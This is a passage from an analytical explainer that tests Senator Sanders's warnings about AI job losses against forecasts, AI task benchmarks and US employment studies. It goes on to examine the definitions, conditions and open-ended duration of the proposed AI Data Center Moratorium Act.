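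| McKinsey Global Institute, 2026 | US workers who may need a new occupation | 2035 | Gross | 6–16 million |
| World Economic Forum, January 2025 | Jobs worldwide, all causes | 2030 | Both | 92 million lost, 170 million created, net gain of 78 million |
| Amodei, May 2025 | US unemployment rate | 1–5 years | Net | Could reach 10–20% |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Effect of AI on US unemployment | 1 year | Net | Not noticeable |
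| Berger, October 2026 | Lasting mass unemployment | Years to decades | Net | Unlikely |

The staff estimate is more than six times Goldman's figure, although both are gross estimates covering about a decade. Most of the gap comes from their starting assumptions. Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. If customers bought no more than before, employers could then make the same products with 13% fewer workers (1 − 1/1.15), which gives a rough scale for the job losses.

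The staff based their estimate on tasks and did not work out what the total would mean for productivity. If machines replace 58% of jobs, the other 42% of workers produce everything that the whole workforce produces now. Output per worker would rise to 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4 times today's level, which is growth of roughly 9% a year for ten years. By the staff's own count, productivity has risen by 150% since 1973, so they are in effect predicting almost as large an increase in one decade as in the past five. Sanders does expect a revolution on that scale, but much slower productivity growth would imply far fewer than 97 million lost jobs.

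Berger also asks what would happen to the extra output in forecasts that combine very fast growth with mass unemployment. In the staff's scenario, if the displaced workers stayed idle, the economy would produce only as much as it does today. For the economy to grow quickly as well, somebody would have to buy the additional goods and services, and that spending would create some demand for labor unless machines could do all of the new work too.

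The forecasters also disagree with Sanders about timing. He described a rapid transformation already under way, but Briggs found that companies have tended to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

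Goldman's economists expect AI's larger effects on employment to come after 2027. If they are right, a stable labor market today is only weak evidence against large job losses later.

### Tests on real tasks

Researchers can also test how well AI systems do work that people are paid for. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

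At the launch, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Progress like this is the best support for Suleyman's claim about tasks.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and video production. Half of them had taken a human more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system passed on only 2.5% of projects. That baseline is more than a year old and doesn't describe current systems, because AI agents have improved a great deal since.

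The two results from autumn 2025 differ widely because the tests involve different amounts of work. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the AI produces one piece of work. A freelance project may require dozens of consistent files in several formats, and one corrupted video can make the whole project fail.

METR, whose finding Sanders cited, measures the length of tasks instead. Its researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. The longer a task takes a person, the more often the models fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

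chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Sanders quoted that figure correctly, and if anything it understated the recent pace. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or about six and a half years at the pace Sanders cited and about four years at the faster pace.

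But a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If a model has a horizon of ten hours and β is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person two and a half hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes. An employer who can check the work cheaply may accept the lower rate, though one who would be sued over a mistake probably won't.

### Why a passed test may not cost a job

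Jobs include duties that don't come with clear instructions, such as figuring out what the client wants, noticing that a file is missing, and taking the blame when things go wrong. McCrory reported in July 2026 that no occupation in the O*NET database had all of its tasks handled by Claude, Anthropic's model. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich with shrinking meat and a growing bun, because people spend less time on the core tasks and more on supervising and checking. Lichtenberg also reports the political writer Richard Hanania's view that managers keep employees partly to have people to boss around and someone to share the blame.

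Demand matters too, as it did in JPMorgan Chase's forecast for its operations team. In simple terms:

jobs after = jobs before × share of the work left to people × growth in demand

When Amodei spoke of automating 90% of a job, he was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. If AI does 90% of a lawyer's work, each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. Lawyers then keep all their jobs only if demand for legal work also grows tenfold. If demand triples, 70% of the jobs disappear. Cheaper legal advice would surely attract new clients, but a tenfold increase within a few years seems unlikely, and Amodei warned that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did.

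The argument also fails if AI learns to do the last 10%. Sanders worried about this, and no test of today's models can rule it out.

### Robots and manual work

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks all involve work on a computer, so they are of little use for judging the jobs of the fast food workers, stockers, janitors and care aides in the staff's table. Amazon's warehouses are a better test for jobs like these. Acemoglu told Weise that no other company has the same incentive to automate, and Amazon designs its buildings around its robots.

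In its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, Amazon used 1,000 robots and needed a quarter fewer workers in 2024 than it would have without automation. It expected to need about half as many in 2026. At Stone Mountain, the projected refit would let as few as 2,800 people process 10% more items than 4,000 did before, which is 36% less labor per item. The HELP staff predicted a larger reduction, with machines replacing 81% of the people who move freight and stock by hand nationwide within ten years. Even Amazon's robotics team ultimately aimed to automate only 75% of operations.

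Amazon made its first big investment in warehouse robots in 2012, and its US workforce has more than tripled since 2018. For years, its sales grew so fast that it needed more workers even though the robots saved labor. But Amazon's executives now hope to double sales by 2033 without adding workers.

Most of the manual workers in the staff's table work in places much less orderly than a warehouse. Farley described a worker at a Ford plant in Germany who used a bicycle tire and a wooden slat to close the tailgate of a truck that had gotten stuck on the line. A home health aide has to improvise like that all day, in a different home for each patient, and a mistake can injure someone.

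Trucking may be easier to automate than either, because one task takes up most of the job. Sanders pointed out that self-driving trucks are already on the road in Texas. Aurora, which develops them, told investors that it could cut its customers' driver costs by about 24–40%. A driverless truck eliminates the driver's whole job on that route, including tasks GPT-4.1 might have rated as hard to automate. The staff's 47% estimate for truck drivers could be too low if driverless trucks spread to most highways, or far too high if they stay on a few routes in good weather.

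## What employment data show so far

Sanders cited the Stanford study's 16% relative decline as evidence when he told the Senate that AI was already affecting workers. In the Congressional Record, he gives computer programming and customer service as examples of exposed jobs and concludes that AI is "already making it harder for young college graduates to find decent jobs."

Sanders quoted the figure correctly, including the word "relative". But the researchers studied young workers with or without degrees and did not establish that AI caused the decline.

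### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. The title refers to young workers in jobs exposed to AI, who may be the first to feel effects that later reach other people. An August 2026 revision uses data through June 2026 and changes some of the methods.

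ADP runs payroll for companies that employ more than 26 million people. For their main sample, the researchers kept only companies with records for every month since January 2021, which left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. This prevents new ADP customers from looking like job growth, but it also leaves out start-ups. The sample also has larger shares of large companies and AI-exposed jobs than the economy as a whole.

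The researchers divided employees into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. They used GPT-4's task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to rank occupations by exposure to AI, then split the occupations into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed. Each group has the same number of occupations, but the most exposed group has 38.3% of the employees and the least exposed has 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month.

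### What a 16% relative decline means

A relative decline compares two groups over the same period:

relative change = (exposed jobs after ÷ exposed jobs before) ÷ (other jobs after ÷ other jobs before) − 1

Imagine a town with 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. Very different events there could all produce a relative decline of 16%:

| What happens in the town | Exposed jobs after | Other jobs after | Total after | Relative change |
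|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs shrink a little while others grow | 950 | 1,130 | 2,080 | −16% |
| Both kinds grow, but exposed jobs barely do | 1,008 | 1,200 | 2,208 | −16% |
| 87 people take other jobs instead of exposed ones | 913 | 1,087 | 2,000 | −16% |
| Employers cut exposed jobs and nothing replaces them | 840 | 1,000 | 1,840 | −16% |

Total employment rises in the first two cases. In the third, nobody is out of work, but each person who chooses nursing over programming lowers one count and raises the other, and both changes widen the gap. Only the last case resembles the mass displacement that Sanders fears.

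The real figures are closest to a mixture of the first and third cases. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That is a 19% decline relative to the less exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), but total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

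The first result that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in their revised paper is that they found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

### How the estimate has changed

The Stanford estimate of the gap rose from 13% with data through July 2025 to 16% with data through September 2025 and 19% with data through June 2026. Part of that increase comes from a change in how the researchers measured the gap. The 13% and 16% came from a statistical model that compared occupations within the same company, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI. The 19% is the simple comparison above, and by that measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

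The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations, which changed the within-company estimates more than it changed the simple comparison. Sanders's 16% came from the within-company method, the less stable of the two, but both still show a decline.

Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Workers over 40 show no comparable gap. Among the youngest workers, losses are greatest in jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The decline is also sharpest in states where people use Claude most, though these states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

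The researchers suggest that AI substitutes better for textbook knowledge than for knowledge gained through practice, which new graduates mostly lack. Their evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the link between textbook knowledge and weak job growth is no longer statistically significant once they account for education.

The decline comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which people leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and for young workers it has fallen at least as much in the exposed ones. If employers were replacing their existing staff with AI, one would expect the opposite. (Researchers in California did find suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.)

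### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, so timing alone can't separate the effect of higher rates from that of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Construction, for example, reacts strongly but has little exposure to AI. With this measure included, the estimated gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the measure uses interest-rate changes from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

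Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop returned relative employment to its earlier level by November 2022, and it then kept falling for more than three years. Over-hiring explains the early part of the drop well, but not why it continued.

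Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. Adjusting for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

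Other economists blame remote work, which may make employers reluctant to hire beginners they can't easily train. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and junior hiring in online profiles and job postings. The Stanford researchers followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found the link. They think the different data sources explain the disagreement.

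Young people also suffer most from any hiring slowdown, because they still need to be hired. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a general slowdown could look like an effect of AI. But the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

A comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, raises more serious doubts about the size of the gap. For 2022 to 2024, the survey shows a gap of 2.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, while ADP's records show 13.2 points. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The main differences are in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Part of the difference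 comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Another possible reason is that young people whom ADP's larger customers no longer hire are finding similar work elsewhere.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, the researchers call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet definitively tell whether AI is the cause. According to the Stanford dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and the earlier losses probably had other causes.

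### Studies of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for much larger changes. Its researchers measured how the mix of occupations shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, reasoning that mass automation would shrink the share of people in the jobs most exposed to AI. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that this share stayed remarkably steady. They also found no sign that a growing share of unemployed people came from exposed occupations.

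The occupational mix was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the speedup began before ChatGPT. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to government records of their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in any of the 11, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. This is one of the strongest results on the skeptical side, because Humlum and Vestergaard knew who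 used the tools instead of inferring it from job titles. However, their data end in 2024, before companies began using AI agents widely.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study of 321 US occupations for the investment firm Apollo, also found no detectable effect on employment. But after 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, and the lowest earners fared worst. The Stanford team, by contrast, found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Both teams agree that employers have not cut their total workforce in exposed occupations, but they disagree on whether AI is hurting the wages of people with jobs or the prospects of people looking for them.

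### Why the findings differ

The small size of the Stanford group explains most of the apparent conflict. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, or about 4% of all employees. An 11% drop among them removes fewer than 1 job in 200 from the total, which would be hard to detect in a study of the whole workforce. The Yale researchers say their method could miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one.

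Findings also depend on whether researchers study hiring or layoffs. If a company stops recruiting junior programmers, the earnings and hours of its current programmers, which Humlum and Vestergaard measured, could stay the same for years while new graduates find fewer openings.

Differences between countries may explain part of this, but not all of it. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar harm to the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing makes the harm hard to attribute simply to ChatGPT, which wasn't available until November of that year.

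Even among recent graduates, the results depend on the measure. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first. Their early earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. These findings support Sanders's remark about young college graduates better than the study he cited does.

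*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

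Both findings can be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but she earns less than she expected. A decline among graduates in the most exposed majors can also be hard to see in an average for all graduates, especially in a survey with few people of the relevant age and occupation.

### The official figures at the end of 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the Bureau of Labor Statistics release, lists 6.9 million unemployed people.

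The same release reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the previous two months. The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4% because people left the labor force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. The unemployment rate is a poor test of Sanders's warning because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But the figures don't point to AI as the cause of the job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs in November, 31,000, while spending on AI helped manufacturers add 13,000.

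White-collar employment gives more reason for concern. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path. They write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, which matches the Stanford finding.

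The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, but the figure alone doesn't show what caused it.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Announced layoffs are weaker evidence of AI job losses than job openings that employers never post, though layoffs get more attention. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. From January to September 2025, employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI and 208,227 to economic conditions, according to *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*.

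The number of layoffs attributed to AI can change abruptly. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) attributes about 50,000 of October 2025's layoffs to AI, though that is probably the total for the year through October. Even so, the year's count nearly tripled in one month. A handful of large announcements probably caused the increase, since AI's capabilities didn't triple that month.

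Employers also choose which reason to give for layoffs. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering employees and customers. Companies may also scale back cuts after announcing them, and their layoff announcements don't include jobs they decided not to fill.

The Senate HELP Committee staff's table of companies has the same weaknesses. Besides Walmart's 70,000 cuts over five years, it includes 27,000 layoffs at Amazon since 2022 and buyouts at UnitedHealth Group meant to cut at least 30,000 people. The staff pair the buyouts with UnitedHealth's statement to investors that AI would direct more than half of its calls in 2025. Directing a call is very different from doing the work of the person who answers it, and the staff don't show that the buyouts were connected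 to the use of AI. Even if AI had caused every cut at the three companies, the total of 127,000 would be about 0.1% of the staff estimate.

A survey of workers gives a larger number. In the summer of 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, and about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Twice as many said they had gotten a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% reported a promotion related to it. If 3% is right for the whole workforce, about 5 million people have lost a job to AI, or roughly 1.4 million a year. But with so few respondents, the true share could easily be 2% or 4%, and dismissed workers may not know whether AI was the real reason. The estimate also leaves out people who never got a first job.

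### Nearly 10 million jobs a year

The staff estimate averages 9.7 million lost jobs a year, or about 800,000 a month, which would roughly double the usual losses from downsizing and closures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' wider count of layoffs and discharges has recently been around 20 million a year, and an extra 9.7 million would raise it by nearly half. The wider count also includes people dismissed for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs end.

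Such an increase would be easy to see in the data. If everyone displaced in a single year stayed unemployed, the number of unemployed people would rise from 6.9 million to 16.6 million, and the unemployment rate from 4.0% to about 9.6%. New jobs could keep the rate down, but the layoffs would still appear in the records. Employers could avoid layoffs by not replacing people who leave, but employment in exposed occupations would then fall quickly, and in the ADP sample it has grown.

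The Stanford gap gives a rough idea of the actual pace of job losses. If AI caused the whole gap and the economy resembled the ADP sample, young workers would have about 1.5 million fewer jobs after three and a half years than they otherwise would, equal to about 0.9% of all US jobs. That is around 400,000 a year, about one twenty-fourth of the staff's annual average. Both assumptions probably make the figure too high, because accounting for education halves the gap and AI-exposed jobs are more common in the sample than in the country.

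The data therefore rule out the idea that AI is already replacing jobs at the staff's average rate. They can't rule out 97 million lost jobs by 2035, because the losses need not arrive evenly. The same total could build up in several ways:

| How yearly losses grow | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total after 5 years | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number every year | 9.7 million | 9.7 million | 48.5 million | 9.7 million |
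| 50% more each year | 0.9 million | 1.3 million | 11.3 million | 32.9 million |
| Twice as many each year | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | 2.9 million | 48.5 million |

If losses double every year, the first two years look almost normal, and 97% of the losses come in the second half of the decade. A senator who waited for clear evidence in the unemployment rate would have very little time to act, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously before the data confirm it. But a slow start also makes the staff's total harder to reach, because employers would have to eliminate more than a quarter of today's jobs in the final year alone. No earlier technology on record eliminated jobs nearly that fast, and the Yale researchers point out that computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces fully.

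The staff estimate also requires large losses among people whom AI has barely affected so far. The staff expect 40% of home health aide jobs to disappear, but employment has grown more among young aides than among older ones. Among stock clerks, employment trends vary little with age. But in its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found muted signs of the same divergence among workers up to age 34. The staff's scenario will become more plausible if the gap keeps spreading to older workers and employers begin to dismiss people as well as hire fewer.

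## What the data center bill would prohibit and for how long

On 25 March 2026, a month after his speech, Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he announced that day with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. The bill would halt work on AI data centers across the country until Congress passes laws regulating AI. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. The staff estimate of 97 million lost jobs does not appear in the bill.

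Sanders's office published a draft dated 24 March. S. 4214, the version the U.S. Senate received the next day, has only a few typographical differences. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* that the two bills are identical. The House sent its version to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Foreign Affairs, the second presumably because of the export ban.

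The bill opens with findings, which would state Congress's reasons for acting but not require anyone to do anything. Sanders reused much of his speech in them, including some of its errors. He again applies Suleyman's forecast to "most white-collar work" instead of tasks, and he attaches a ten-year deadline to the predictions by Gates and Farley that neither man gave in full. He is slightly more careful about Bezos than in the speech, adding the word "reportedly", but he still mentions plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

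Only one finding describes a data center, Meta's site in Louisiana, which would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. No finding mentions water or electricity bills. The other findings cover job losses, surveillance, the danger of human extinction, and AI executives who have said they would accept a slowdown.

### Which sites count

A site is an "artificial intelligence data center" under the bill if it passes three tests:

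1. Its buildings and equipment stand on a single site or on connected sites.
2. One company, or a group of companies under common control, owns or operates them.
3. Either (a) someone uses them to develop or run AI models "at scale", or (b) the site has a capacity or peak load of more than 20 MW and has the kind of power supply or cooling that AI hardware usually needs.

A site meets part (b) if it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) or has liquid cooling. Liquid cooling means that liquid flows to individual components or the electronics sit in a bath of it. Using chilled water to cool the air in the room doesn't count.

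AI chips use a lot of power in a small space, which makes their heat hard to remove with fans. An inspector could therefore apply part (b) by looking at the equipment, without knowing what software the servers run. The 20 MW threshold is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes.

The first two tests make it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by dividing up a campus. Four adjoining 15 MW buildings owned by subsidiaries of the same company would count as one 60 MW site. Four such buildings in different towns would count separately, each below 20 MW, so the halt would apply to them only if someone used them for AI at scale.

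Three invented sites show how the definition works:

| Site | AI "at scale"? | Over 20 MW? | High-power racks or liquid cooling? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW liquid-cooled cluster where a university trains AI models | Unclear | No | Yes | Only if its work is "at scale" |
| 30 MW air-cooled cloud site with 8 kilowatts per rack | Depends on its customers | Yes | No | Only if customers run AI there "at scale" |
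| 25 MW liquid-cooled site for weather simulation, with no AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weather site would count as an AI data center under the bill even though nobody uses it for AI. The bill has no exemption for universities, hospitals or government laboratories. A larger cloud site could fall outside the bill because its racks use less power.

The other two cases depend on the meaning of "at scale", which the sponsors did not define. They could have set a threshold for the number of chips, the number of users, or the amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to models trained with more than a stated number of calculations. The phrase could be read broadly enough to cover the 30 MW cloud site if it runs a spam filter for millions of email accounts, or so narrowly that it might cover only the largest AI companies. The sponsors did not tell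 any agency to settle the question, so courts would probably have to.

Part (a) also depends on how people use a site now, but an unfinished building isn't in use yet. A court would probably consider how the owner intends to use it. A company could still build a 15 MW site for ordinary cloud services and later decide to run AI there. The bill prohibits construction and upgrading, not use, so the company could do so unless the change required new equipment that counted as an upgrade.

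Short descriptions of the bill tend to omit these details. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), refers to "high-performance server racks" instead of giving the 20-kilowatt test. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's briefing, *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), describes the covered sites by their power demand. Someone who knew only the power threshold would expect the bill to cover the 30 MW cloud site and exempt the university's cluster, and might be wrong about both.

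### Unfinished projects and existing sites

From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers could not "commence or proceed". Because of the word "proceed", a company with a half-built data center would have to stop work, even if it had every permit it needed. Many moratoriums are milder. New York's one-year pause, for instance, stops the state from issuing certain environmental permits for large data centers.

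Companies could keep running their existing data centers. How much they could improve those centers depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes this part of the bill as a halt on "the expansion of existing data centers". On that reading, a company could replace the chips in an existing data center as long as it didn't make the site bigger.

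Under a stricter reading of the bill, replacing old servers with faster ones could count as upgrading a data center, because the bill defines an AI data center to include equipment such as server racks.

Suppose a company has a 100 MW site and can buy new chips that do twice as many calculations for the same electricity. Under the milder reading, it could double the site's compute without expanding the building or its power supply. Under the stricter one, it would have to keep its old chips and might not know whether it could replace broken ones. A sentence distinguishing repairs from upgrades would remove that uncertainty, but the sponsors did not include one.

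### What Congress would have to do to lift the halt

The halt would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that "ensure" all of the following:

- **Approval of AI products.** The federal government reviews and approves them before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future.
- **Gains for workers.** Policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers, and AI companies' wealth is shared with the American people.
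- **Limits on future data centers.** Every AI data center built or upgraded after the halt has to meet five conditions:
  1. It doesn't raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills.
  2. It doesn't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
  3. The communities it would affect can approve or reject it.
  4. It gets no government subsidy.
  5. It creates union jobs with strong labor standards.

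The moratorium would continue until Congress passed these laws and at least one of them expressly stated that the moratorium was over.

The jobs condition connects the bill most closely to Sanders's February warning, but it is one of the least specific conditions. The sponsors don't name any policy that would prevent displacement, and they left out the 32-hour week, the automation tax and the stock for workers that Sanders's staff proposed in October. It is also unclear how much displacement the policies would have to prevent. Some workers lose their jobs to new technology every year, so a law that prevented all displacement would be extraordinarily strict. A retraining program might meet a loose version of the condition, though retraining helps people after they lose their jobs.

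American drug companies must show that a new medicine is "safe and effective" before they can sell it. Regulators can test a drug against a particular disease, but people use the same AI model for legal research, homework and companionship. A later Congress would have to decide which agency reviews AI products, what counts as one, and whether each update needs a new approval.

Some of the limits on data centers would be nearly impossible to meet if Congress took them literally. Making concrete and steel releases carbon dioxide, so almost any large new building makes climate change slightly worse. Congress would presumably set a threshold or let companies offset their emissions, but the bill has no rule for either.

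The local veto raises the question of who counts as "affected". It could be only the nearest town, but the effects may spread much further. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that a data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for everyone in the utility's service region. If everyone in the region got a vote, a town that wanted the project could be outvoted by its neighbors.

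Sanders's allies could defend the broad conditions as a source of bargaining power. AI companies have fought many proposed regulations, but under a halt they could not expand in the United States until Congress passed some. That would give them a strong reason to help write laws on safety and jobs instead of blocking them. WilmerHale similarly describes New York's pause as leverage for developing general standards.

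Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, argues that worries about extinction, household costs and jobs do not "lead to halting data center construction" if lawmakers address them in good faith. Congress could, for example, require approval of AI products without stopping construction. But Sanders argues that Congress is far behind and needs time. Omaar's criticism is stronger on household utility bills, since regulators could charge data centers more for power while construction continued.

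### No end date

The bill sets no end date for the halt, no deadline for Congress to act, and no date on which lawmakers must vote on whether to continue it. Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the halt "temporary", and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) calls the bill a "reasonable pause". The 2023 open letter that the sponsors quote in their findings called for a pause of at least six months.

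The halt could therefore last weeks or decades. A fixed end date would also have a weakness, because companies could wait for it to pass. The sponsors could have combined the two approaches, for instance with a two-year limit that Congress could extend.

Any later Congress could end the halt by repealing the act, whether or not it had met the conditions, because one Congress can't prevent the next from changing a law. The conditions are therefore more a political commitment than a legal barrier. But repeal would require majorities in both chambers, usually including 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congressional inaction now favors opponents of AI regulation, but under the act it would keep construction stopped, and 41 senators could block a bill to restart it.

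The financial data and analysis company S&P Global (2026) said the bill's sweeping scope and "vague plan suggest theatrics", though it noted that this was the first proposal for a national moratorium. The bill is fairly concrete about the halt itself and vague mostly about the conditions for ending it, which makes it hard for a company to guess when it could build again.

### Reports and inspections by the Energy Department

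The secretary of energy would have to send Congress a report every quarter on each AI data center and publish it on the department's website. The reports would cover:

- energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions;
- wastewater, heat, noise and the chemicals used in cooling;
- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs at the site;
- financing, and agreements about land, utilities or dealings with governments;
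- a certification that the site has received no federal, state or local subsidies.

This would fill a gap in public data. Estimates of data centers' environmental effects vary greatly because researchers can't see the companies' own data, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. When a federal agency tested a voluntary survey of data centers' energy use, only 9 of the 50 facilities it contacted replied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

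The secretary could demand more than that survey required. The bill provides for subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and lets the secretary make future permits depend on compliance. These powers would cover both existing and new data centers and would not expire when the halt ends. Congress could also pass the reporting rules without the halt.

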